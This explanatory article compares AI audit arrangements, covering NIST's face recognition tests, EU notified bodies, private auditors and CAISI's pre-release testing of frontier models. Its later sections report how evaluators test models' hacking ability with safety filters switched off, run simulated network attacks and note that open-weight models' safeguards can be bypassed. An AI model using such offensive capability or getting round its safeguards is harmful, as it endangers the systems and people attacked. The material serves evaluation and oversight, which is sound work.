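# Government-run and government-sanctioned AI audits: NIST evaluation, notified bodies and private auditors compared

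## What makes an AI audit government-run or government-sanctioned?

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system or its developer against stated criteria, and it ends in a reported finding. Developers routinely check their own systems, but a buyer, a regulator or a member of the public may want a finding from someone with less at stake. That auditor can be a civil servant, a private firm that the state has formally approved, or a private firm without any approval.

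An audit is government-run when a public agency conducts it. It is government-sanctioned when a public authority has approved a private body to conduct it, usually because a law attaches consequences to that body's verdict. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a public agency, has long tested AI. The European Union relies more on approved private assessors, or "notified bodies". Its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, gives them a role in checking some of the systems it classifies as high-risk. Private auditors without government approval work alongside both.

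Suppose a company develops a face recognition system and sells it to an airport. Cameras photograph people in the terminal, and the software compares each face with stored photographs and alerts a guard when it finds a match. In *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT)*, testimony to a committee of the US Congress in 2020, Romine, then director of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, described two errors such software can make. A false positive occurs when it matches photographs of two different people, and a false negative occurs when it fails to match two photographs of the same person. At the airport, a false positive may lead guards to stop an innocent traveller, and a false negative may let a wanted person through.

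### Measuring, judging and vouching

A laboratory that runs software on a million labelled photographs and counts the mistakes has evaluated the software. The count alone does not show whether the software is good enough, because no one has yet set a limit on mistakes. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a NIST primer, makes the same point about products in general. A test supplies evidence about whether a product meets its requirements, but does not include a statement that it does.

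Suppose the airport's contract allows at most one false match in every 100,000 comparisons. Checking the system against that requirement is conformity assessment. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's standard vocabulary, defines the term as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". The requirements can be detailed or general, and the assessment can find that they are not met. EU product law uses the term more narrowly, for the procedure by which a manufacturer shows that a product meets the legal requirements that apply to it. The AI Act calls this procedure internal control when the manufacturer carries it out without an outside assessor.

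In the technical sense used by ISO/IEC, an audit means gathering relevant information and evaluating it objectively to find out how far something meets its requirements, which the auditor must know before starting. An auditor at the airport might read the developer's records of its training data, review the log of past alerts, and watch how the guards respond to a new one. People usually use "AI audit" more loosely, for anything from that sort of inquiry to an evaluation alone. NIST's face recognition tests are evaluations. NIST measures and publishes error rates, and the airport has to decide whether they are low enough.

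If a system passes, the result may be a written statement, which the ISO/IEC vocabulary calls a declaration when the developer issues it and a certification when an independent body does. In accreditation, an authoritative body confirms that a certifier or laboratory is competent and impartial for a defined kind of work. The accreditor does not examine the AI system itself.

A certificate gives assurance only about what it covers. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a standard that covers a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element will not give anyone confidence that the pot is electrically safe. Similarly, a certificate of accuracy on well-lit portraits would give the airport little confidence if its cameras look down on a dim corridor. A certificate also has no legal force unless a law or contract refers to it. ISO/IEC note that a statement of conformity conveys assurance but is not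 by itself a contractual or other legal guarantee.

### First, second and third parties

The same vocabulary classifies assessors by their relation to the product. A test of the face recognition system by the developer's own engineers is a first-party assessment. A test by the airport before it buys the system is a second-party assessment, because the airport has an interest in the product as its user. A third party is independent of the provider and has no such interest, so an outside laboratory would normally qualify.

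An audit by an outside company is normally a third-party audit, but work by a consultant who acts on the developer's behalf and under its control counts as first-party. ISO/IEC also distinguish independence, which is freedom from another organization's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. A laboratory that the developer does not control may still lack impartiality because it wants its contract renewed.

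A state agency can be a second party under this scheme. ISO/IEC's examples of second parties include government procurement organizations and regulators that protect consumers, because they represent the interests of users. NIST describes its face recognition tests as independent government evaluations, and they are independent of the developers. But Romine told Congress that the results help the US government decide where and how to deploy the technology, and that NIST was advising US Customs and Border Protection on its system for matching travellers' faces. NIST is a third party if it is considered on its own, but if the federal government is treated as one organization, the tester is also a large customer. "Government-run" and "third-party" are therefore separate labels, and either can apply to an audit without the other.

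### Four arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the government does the testing itself. NIST is a measurement and standards agency within the US Department of Commerce, founded in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. According to IEEE's *NIST*, an overview from the engineers' association, the agency neither regulates industries nor makes standards compulsory. Since 2000 it has tested face recognition algorithms free of charge for any organization worldwide. An airport's supplier can choose whether to submit its algorithm, so a government-run test need not be compulsory. Developers submit prototypes, which Romine said are not necessarily available as mature products, so a good score measures the submitted algorithm, not the system installed at the airport.

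The state can also appoint private assessors. Notified bodies come from the EU's product-safety system, the one behind the CE mark on toys and machinery. Laws in that system set essential requirements, technical standards supply the detail, and for some products the manufacturer must bring in an approved assessor. The EU's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008) codified the system, replacing a 1993 decision, and gave lawmakers a range of assessment procedures, from lenient to strict, to choose from according to risk. *Notification*, a guide from the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that a national authority verifies and designates each body, then officially informs the European Commission and the other member states. Notified bodies take their name from this last step.

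The 2008 decision also set stricter requirements for notified bodies, since experience had shown that the older criteria did not ensure uniformly high performance. The EU was therefore already dealing with uneven assessors long before it had a law on AI. Under the decision, the CE mark is a declaration by the manufacturer, not the government, that the product meets all applicable requirements, and the manufacturer takes full responsibility for its compliance.

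The 2008 decision allows a law to assign conformity assessment to public authorities, manufacturers or notified bodies, and the AI Act leaves much of this work to developers. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that the provider of a biometric system, such as the airport's, may assess the system itself (internal control) if it fully applies harmonised standards, which are European technical standards written at the Commission's request. Otherwise, it needs a notified body.

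The United States, like Europe, appoints private assessors. Carnahan and Phelps describe how the Occupational Safety and Health Administration recognizes private laboratories to assess products for use in workplaces, and how the Federal Communications Commission approves private bodies to certify radio transmitters.

Third, a law may require an audit without the government approving any auditors. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year, but employers must find the auditor themselves. A similar rule for face recognition would require the airport to produce an audit report but leave it to judge which auditors to trust. The word "sanctioned" only partly fits such audits, because the state requires them but doesn't approve who does them. The law creates demand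 for audits but does little to ensure that auditors are competent.

Finally, a developer may hire an auditor by choice. The airport's supplier might do so to reassure buyers, and the contract between the two firms would then settle what the auditor examines and who reads the report. Some developers are freer in this choice than others. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six large AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight in late September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI of every kind). The six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). This looks like private auditing,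 because no statute requires it and the companies do the hiring, but a White House task force set the deadline, according to the headline of The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company that has made a promise to a president is probably less free to drop its auditor than one that hired an auditor to impress customers.

NIST's *Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) advises other US agencies to start from the risk when choosing an arrangement. An agency weighs the consequences of a product's failing its requirements against the cost of demonstrating that it meets them. Carnahan and Phelps call the result a "confidence point" and concede that it can only be estimated. A developer's own declaration is enough where failure matters little, or where penalties and recalls work well. The agency should also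 consider whether it needs to do the assessment itself and has the resources to keep doing it. The airport's system is a hard case for this approach because, although a developer can withdraw faulty software within hours, nobody can undo a wrongful detention, and the traveller who suffers it never agreed to use the product. That seems a reason to want an assessor other than the seller, though it does not settle whether the assessor should be a public agency or a private firm.

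### Six questions for comparing them

An airport or a traveller would want to know much more about an audit than whether it is "government-run" or "government-sanctioned". The answers to six questions provide the rest.

1. Who writes the criteria? A limit on false matches could come from a legislature, a standards committee, the airport's tender or the developer's own policy. A strict assessor with lax criteria will pass almost anything.

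2. Who picks the assessor? Approving assessors and picking one for a particular job are different powers. A member state decides which firms may act as notified bodies, but the 2008 decision speaks of a notified body "chosen by the manufacturer".

3. Who pays? NIST charges developers nothing for its face recognition tests, so the public bears the cost. Notified bodies have contracts with the providers they assess, and Jacobs and colleagues, who themselves work for Germany's accreditation body, report that scholars have criticized the AI Act for this.

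4. What may the assessor see? One assessor may get only the finished software and feed it photographs. Another may also get the training data, the source code and the record of past errors, and so have some chance of finding out why the software fails as well as how often.

5. Who sees the result? NIST posts the results for every face recognition algorithm it evaluates, along with the developer's name. A private auditor's report may go to the developer and no further, unless a law or the contract provides otherwise.

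6. What follows a failure? If the supplier's algorithm does badly in NIST's tests, the airport can still buy it, and NIST has no power to stop the sale. If the AI Act requires a notified body's certificate and the supplier cannot get one, it may not lawfully put the system on the EU market. After a bad private audit, the consequences depend on what the supplier has promised, and to whom.

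## How does NIST test AI systems?

One of NIST's longest-running tests of AI is its evaluation of face recognition software. Developers send in algorithms, NIST runs them all on the same hidden photographs, and anyone can look up the scores. Older documents call the program the Face Recognition Vendor Test. Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms?* explains that in 2023 NIST split it into one program for recognizing people and another for analysing images of faces, for instance to estimate age.

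### From submission to leaderboard

A developer first has to fit its software to a common interface. NIST's *FRVT Ongoing 1:1 API* defines that interface for comparing two photographs and refers developers to shared rules on participation, hardware and operating systems. Since every algorithm takes in photographs and returns scores in the same way, NIST can test it without the source code or training data. This makes the test easy to repeat across hundreds of algorithms, but while NIST can count an algorithm's mistakes, it often has to infer their cause.

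Testing runs continuously, although Biometric Update's *NIST face iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* reported an interruption in July 2025. NIST lets a developer submit to the main tracks once every four months. This limit probably makes it harder for developers to tune their software to the hidden photographs by trial and error, as they might if they could submit daily.

Most of the photographs come from government sources, such as police mugshots, visa applications and border crossings. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) used a main collection of 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people. Developers never receive the test photographs. If they did, they could train their software on them, and a high score might show only that the software had memorized those photographs.

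NIST tests face recognition software on two tasks. In one-to-one verification, the software compares two photographs to check whether they show the same person, as a passport gate does. In one-to-many identification, it searches for a face in a database, called a gallery, as an airport would need to do to spot wanted people in its terminal.

The results go on a public leaderboard. For one-to-many search, it ranks algorithms by accuracy, shows how errors vary with sex and region of birth, and lists speed and memory use.

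### Two error rates and one threshold

The software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score. Whoever operates it picks a threshold, and the software treats any pair that scores at or above the threshold as a match. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a set of explanatory slides, defines the two basic error rates, which come to this:

False match rate (FMR) = different-person pairs scoring at or above the threshold ÷ all different-person pairs

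False non-match rate (FNMR) = same-person pairs scoring below the threshold ÷ all same-person pairs

Developers choose their own scales for match scores. One algorithm's scores may run from 0 to 1 and another's from 300 to 10,000, and neither score is a probability that two photographs match, so comparing two algorithms at the same threshold would be meaningless. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to produce the same false match rate, then compares how many true matches each one misses. In March 2026, for example, an algorithm from the company Iris ID missed 1.08% of true matches between border photographs at a false match rate of one in a million. It ranked 112th out of more than 350, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

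Suppose NIST tests the airport supplier's algorithm on 10,000 same-person pairs and one billion different-person pairs. At a threshold of 60, the algorithm misses 50 of the same-person pairs, so its false non-match rate is 0.5%. It also wrongly matches 10,000 of the different-person pairs, so its false match rate is one in 100,000, which just meets the limit in the airport's contract.

The limit sounds strict, but the airport's gallery holds 10,000 wanted people, and the software compares every traveller with all of them. A traveller who is not in the gallery avoids a false alarm only if all 10,000 comparisons come out right. The chance of that is (1 − FMR) multiplied by itself once for every person in the gallery. For a gallery of N people, the chance of at least one false match is therefore:

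False positive identification rate (FPIR) = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

With an FMR of one in 100,000 and a gallery of 10,000, the result is about 9.5%. If 50,000 travellers pass the cameras each day, guards will receive nearly 4,800 false alarms. The airport can raise the threshold, at a price:

| Threshold | False match rate | False alarms per day | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 in 100,000 | about 4,760 | 0.5% |
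| 70 | 1 in 1 million | about 500 | 1% |
| 80 | 1 in 10 million | about 50 | 3% |

These numbers are invented, but for any given algorithm, a higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more missed matches. At 80 the guards have a manageable number of alarms, but the software misses six times as many wanted people as it did at 60. NIST does a similar calculation for a casino with a gallery of 500 known cheats and 10,000 visitors a day. Even at a false match rate of one in a million, the casino should expect five false alarms a day.

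The formula assumes that the software makes N separate comparisons, but some products adjust their scores to the gallery as a whole, and others search a specially built index. For some of these algorithms, the false alarm rate stays roughly level as the gallery grows. NIST therefore also measures one-to-many search directly. It searches for people who are absent from the gallery and counts how often the software returns anyone at or above the threshold, then searches for people who are present and counts how often the software fails to return them. The airport should ask its supplier for these figures, since a good one-to-one result may not carry over to one-to-many search.

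### Errors by sex, age and region of birth

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups of people. In December 2019, NIST published a study of nearly 200 face recognition algorithms from nearly 100 developers, using more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people. Most of the algorithms were more accurate for some groups than for others. In one-to-one tests, NIST found more false positives for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, often by a factor of 10 to 100. In one-to-many searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots, false positive rates were higher for African American women. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019), a summary of the study, reports that some algorithms avoided this disparity and that the most equitable also ranked among the most accurate.

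The Security Industry Association (2020) read the same results more favorably, pointing out that only four of the 116 algorithms tested on US mugshots had a false match rate above 1% for any demographic group. That is reassuring for someone unlocking a phone, but a false match rate of 1% would be disastrous in one-to-many search. By the formula above, it would produce a false alarm for about 99% of visitors to the casino, even though its gallery holds only 500 people. NIST replies in its slides, under the heading "So what?", that small one-to-one rates usually grow with the size of the gallery.

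The gaps between demographic groups have not closed. The slides, last updated in December 2025, show that one algorithm, at a fixed threshold, has a false match rate of about one in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. NIST calculated both rates by comparing people of the same sex, age group and country of birth, because people who resemble each other are harder to tell apart.

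For one-to-many search, NIST used a gallery of about 350,000 people photographed at border crossings. One algorithm returned a false match from the same group in about one in 16 searches for East Asian women, compared with about one in 1,300 for Eastern European men. Part of this difference comes from the gallery, which has more than five times as many East Asian women as Eastern European men and so offers more chances for a false match. But the rates differ by a factor of about 80, so the algorithm must account for most of the gap. Another algorithm on the leaderboard varied far less between groups, with no group's false match rate more than three times that of Eastern European women.

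NIST attributes such gaps to developers not training their algorithms on diverse faces, or not training them to equalize false positives. It reports that some developers have reduced the gaps since 2019. A buyer can also reduce false alarms by setting the threshold for the group that has the most, as NIST recommends, but the software will then miss more true matches. A system usually cannot change its threshold depending on who is in the photograph.

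NIST's groups only roughly represent the people who would pass through an airport. The agency has no detailed records of ethnicity, so it uses country of birth as a stand-in and picks countries with little recent migration between continents. A result for people born in Ghana or Nigeria may not hold exactly for black travellers born in Chicago.

### Tests for other kinds of AI

In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which extends the use of hidden test data to other tasks. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes it as a voluntary program for analysing the safety of AI models. But NIST's own documents refer to performance, and none of the first three tests covers dangerous abilities. Testing for those is closer to the work of CAISI, NIST's center for evaluating advanced AI.

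NIST's road map for the program (2026) invites two kinds of participant. Data providers contribute a dataset that no one else can access, along with a task to perform on it. Model providers contribute AI models, which NIST runs on every suitable dataset. A hospital could offer a set of scans and learn how well leading models read them, without releasing the scans or running the tests itself. Keeping test data private matters even more here than in face recognition, because developers train large models on so much material that a published test can easily end up in the training data. NIST says it will protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that is not classified.

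The first three tests all ask a model to interpret images. NIST's *AITE Overview* gives their subjects and sizes:

- In 641 trials, the model looks at measurements from a quantum device and estimates whether they show one quantum dot, two or none. Quantum dots are tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons.
- In 10,000 trials, the model sees an image of a small region of a human genome and decides whether a list of genetic variants for that region is correct.
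- In 3,000 trials, the model sees three frames from a video and decides whether they show a public safety event.

NIST promises to publish each model's name, its scores with their margins of uncertainty, and the organization that submitted it. By mid-August 2026, however, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed only one entry, an open-source model labeled "Example Model 1". It did badly on the genome test, where its error rate, averaged across two opposite kinds of mistake, was 56%. Random guessing would have scored about 50%. On the public safety test, it scored 0.069, a weighted sum of both kinds of error, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.031 to 0.104. Another model would need to score well outside that range before anyone could confidently call it better or worse.

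AITE is still small. NIST plans to expand it in four phases, from "a very limited number" of further tests and models to hundreds of tests, and has set no dates for them. NIST chooses the photographs and tasks for its face recognition program, but for AITE it selects from data and tasks that outside data providers propose, and then does the scoring.

### Measuring without certifying

NIST does not pass or fail algorithms in these tests. It states in its *FAQs* on AITE that it "does not approve, recommend, or endorse any proprietary product", and it has long included a similar disclaimer in its face recognition reports. It also warns that a model's score on the current AITE tasks does not indicate how the model will perform on new ones.

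A pass mark for face recognition would be hard to set because the harm from an error depends on how people use the software. NIST compares an aircraft boarding gate with a watchlist at a stadium. At the gate, nearly everyone is in the gallery (the set of enrolled faces), and a false positive may let a stowaway board at the airline's cost. At the stadium, almost no one is in the gallery, and a false positive may lead guards to throw out a bystander. The same algorithm, with the same error rates, could be acceptable at the gate but not at the stadium, so a certificate would have to specify the use as well as the software.

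Companies nonetheless treat the rankings almost as a seal of approval. In August 2026 the supplier IDEMIA Public Security (2026) advertised first place in most of the one-to-many scenarios, including a search of 12 million identities. Contracts often expect or require NIST testing, according to Biometric Update, so buyers give the voluntary tests commercial force. Punishment for misuse also comes from outside NIST. NIST's slides cite the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose system produced thousands of false matches. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, banned the chain from using such technology for five years.

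NIST also publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance for organizations that build or use AI, first published in 2023. It sorts the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The airport would govern by deciding who is responsible for the face recognition system. It would map the risks by working out whom the system could harm, including travellers whom guards wrongly stop, then measure how often that happens, and manage the risk by raising the threshold or switching the system off. The framework sets no maximum false match rate, and NIST does not inspect organizations for compliance. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), an overview page since updated, also lists a concept note for a version of the framework aimed at critical infrastructure.

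NIST does run an accreditation program, but it accredits laboratories, not AI systems.

### From the laboratory to the airport

Critics object that testing an algorithm in a laboratory reveals little about how a system performs in use. In *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores*, Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025) describe the case of Robert Williams, a black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2020 after software misidentified him from a poor surveillance image. In 2024 London police stopped Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime campaigner, because a live system mistook him for a suspect. Independent reviewers of the London force's trials could confirm only eight of 42 matches. Canmetin and colleagues argue that NIST's photographs are too clean for its tests to predict how systems perform in such conditions.

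NIST concedes part of this, agreeing that it doesn't have photographs with every possible defect and that poor images cause more false negatives. A camera may underexpose dark skin or catch a tall person's face at an angle. *How Accurate are Facial Recognition Systems*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise explains that fixed cameras have difficulty getting consistent images of people moving through public places. The airport's cameras are therefore likely to miss more wanted people than a test on visa photographs would suggest.

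NIST has a better answer on false positives, because it found its large demographic gaps in clear, well-lit portraits, whereas Canmetin and colleagues assume that only poor images produce high error rates. A better camera will not fix an algorithm that confuses elderly Nigerian women with one another in good photographs. Poor images may worsen or reduce the problem, depending on the algorithm, and NIST says that no one has fully worked out which.

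The London figure is also weaker evidence against laboratory tests than it looks. Suppose the airport uses the threshold of 80, and two wanted people pass through each day. The software catches both and raises about 50 false alarms, so roughly 96% of alerts are wrong, even though only one innocent traveller in 1,000 sets off an alarm. An accurate system will produce a low share of correct alerts when nearly everyone it scans is innocent. The laboratory result was sound, but the guards also needed to know how rare wanted people are.

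Some failures depend on choices about how the software is used, which a leaderboard cannot measure. Police investigators have traditionally set no similarity threshold, so the software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces whether or not the right person is in the gallery. If that person is absent, every face on the list is a false positive. Only an officer's further work can clear the people listed, and a lower false match rate will not protect them if that work is careless.

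NIST has tried to make its tests more like real use. In a 2021 report, it simulated face recognition at airport departures with real photographs of travellers entering and leaving the United States. This is much closer to airport conditions than a mugshot test, but travellers at a boarding gate face the camera, which a wanted person crossing a terminal may not do. The product may also not be the same software as the prototype that NIST tested. Biometric Update's *Iris biometric verification palm prints tests and cheat sheets coming from NIST* reported that NIST was preparing a report on that gap.

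NIST advises buyers to test the working system too. The airport could use the leaderboard to rule out weak algorithms, then run a large batch of its own photographs through the installed product, count the false alarms for each group of travellers, and set the threshold from those results.

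## How does the US government evaluate frontier models before release?

NIST also evaluates frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. NIST can test a face recognition algorithm by counting its errors at one task, but a frontier model can do many tasks, so evaluators have to choose which abilities to measure. The US government has concentrated on those relevant to national security, above all the ability to break into computer systems. It wants to measure them before a model's public release, when only the developer has a copy, so it depends on developers to hand their models over. A center within NIST has negotiated the terms.

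### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration announced the center in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, two days after the president signed an executive order on AI safety. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic became the first developers to sign agreements with it. Late that year the institute and its British counterpart published the results of their joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

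President Trump rescinded the Biden order on January 20, 2025, but the institute stayed open. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry develop voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), sees a wider shift in federal policy from AI safety (such as getting models to act on human values) to AI security (such as protecting models from cyberattacks).

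In autumn 2026 the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with the administration's new term for AI. Nearly all of its published evaluations carry its earlier name, CAISI.

### What a developer agrees to

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Cybersecurity Dive called this a significant reversal for the Trump administration, which had scrapped security reviews of AI as too burdensome. The White House began to reconsider when Anthropic announced that its latest model, Claude Mythos, was too good at finding software vulnerabilities to release publicly.

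An agreement mainly gives the government early access to models. Under the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, NIST receives major new models before and after their public release.

CAISI can also get a model with some of its safeguards switched off. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests and add separate filters, or system-level safeguards, that block suspicious questions and answers. If a filter stops a model halfway through a hacking test, the model fails even if it could have passed. CAISI therefore tested the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 without these filters, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The models' trained refusals stayed in place, so even these scores may understate what the models can do. When CAISI tests the safeguards themselves, it turns the filters back on to test the same model the public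 uses.

Some of the testing is secret. Officials from across the government take part through a task force at CAISI, and they can test models in classified settings. There they can presumably draw on what intelligence agencies know about real attackers, which a company's own testers would not see. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, wrote that companies could not do national security evaluations on their own.

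Under the agreements, the developer decides whether to release the model. CAISI can tell the developer if it finds something alarming, which NIST hopes will lead to "voluntary product improvements", but the agreements do not give it a veto. The Congressional Research Service points out that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic made no provision for telling the public about the tests. Those agreements also did not cover every frontier developer.

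It is also unclear what a frontier model would have to do to worry CAISI. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, argued that CAISI should publish what it is testing for, because "capability assessments are only as good as the threat models behind them." NIST later removed its press release about the May agreements, according to an editor's note at Cybersecurity Dive.

### The published evaluations

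The model evaluations CAISI has published since 2025 are mostly of Chinese models, with American ones as comparisons. Nearly all the Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them. CAISI runs them on its own cloud servers and needs no agreement with the developer, but it usually has to wait for their public release.

These reports also have a political audience. When CAISI evaluated several DeepSeek models in 2025, Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", according to NIST. The reports are more carefully written, with scores, margins of error and enough detail about the setup for other researchers to check much of the work.

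In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model trailed the best American models by about eight months and performed much like OpenAI's GPT-5. In DeepSeek's own results, it matched models only about two months old.

Both sets of results can be accurate. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, whereas CAISI had committed to a list in advance. CAISI's list also included two non-public benchmarks, so developers were less likely to have trained their models on the answers. On one of these, a test of abstract reasoning, V4 Pro scored 46%, compared with 63% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5.

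To combine the results into a single number, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations, item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ, and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ:

Probability that the model solves the task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a better chance of solving easier tasks. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, with a 95% confidence interval of ±28 points. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260.

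GPT-5.5 scores 460 points higher than V4 Pro, so its odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. CAISI expresses the gap in months by finding when American models were at V4 Pro's level.

A single ability score can hide large differences between subjects. V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on three sets of competition mathematics problems but only about 32% on a hacking benchmark, which CAISI estimated from a subset of the tasks. CAISI weighted the five subjects equally, but a government that cared mainly about hacking might reasonably weight them differently.

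The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI finished its assessment on July 8. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. That puts it about six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on its own set of narrow cyber tasks.

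CAISI's scores, in percent, include these:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 21.4 ± 0.9 | not available | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| PortBench (software) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
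| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |

The margins here are standard errors, so a 95% confidence interval extends about twice as far in each direction. (The 28 points for V4 Pro were already a 95% interval.)

All five models score above 90% on the science questions, so the test is of little use for comparing them. Their scores differ more on PortBench, a test CAISI built and keeps private, in which a model must rewrite a software tool in another programming language. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but on PortBench it scored well below even the older Opus 4.6, which had scored 60% in the DeepSeek evaluation. This could be because developers train their models for the public tests or because PortBench is just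 harder, but the scores alone are not enough to determine which.

The setup also affects the results. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had supplied for the mathematics benchmarks, and scores fell by 5–10% without it. CAISI also limited how much text a model could read and write on each task, and models might solve more tasks with a higher limit. To catch errors in its own setup, CAISI first reproduced some of Z.ai's reported results.

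In CAISI's safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that involved developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. It answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI graded those answers for compliance and detail, not accuracy, so a detailed but inaccurate answer would still count against the model. Even a good safeguard score provides limited assurance for an open-weight model, because people who run it on their own machines can get around its safeguards.

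The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to release the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint preliminary assessment on July 23, so this time the results came out before anyone could download the model. On ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not reach the benchmark's most severe outcome on any task, while the most capable American models reached it on an average of 20 tasks. GLM-5.2 did not reach it either, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

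The institutes also tested the models on a simulated attack on a company's network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got to step 11, Kimi K3 to step 17, and the best American models to between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two most reliable models. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small and weakly defended business systems by itself once someone has given it a way in. They warned that the simulated network had no active defenders and that the test did not penalize models for setting off alarms.

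Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. One success in ten is consistent with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%, and nobody could confidently rank a model with six successes below one with seven.

GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench needs similar caution because it was 24% in the joint assessment but 21.4% in CAISI's own report from the same month. That difference is nearly three times the standard error in CAISI's report, so the two setups probably differed. A gap of two or three points between models scored in different reports may therefore not reflect a real difference between them.

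Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held back the weights for two weeks. The company said it wanted more time to test and strengthen its safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI published its assessment on September 17, almost three weeks after the weights had become public and could no longer be recalled. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), researchers at Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. On a separate index from the research group Epoch AI, the model matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

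### Why the number of test items matters

CAISI also writes guidance for other evaluators. It released a draft on automated benchmarks in early 2026, and in February an international network of ten members, including the UK and the EU, published its own list of agreed practices and open questions. NIST AI 800-3, a more technical document, argues that evaluations of language models are more statistically sound if evaluators explicitly adopt a statistical model for analysing the results, meaning a set of assumptions about how the scores came about. Without one, it is hard to know what a margin of error covers.

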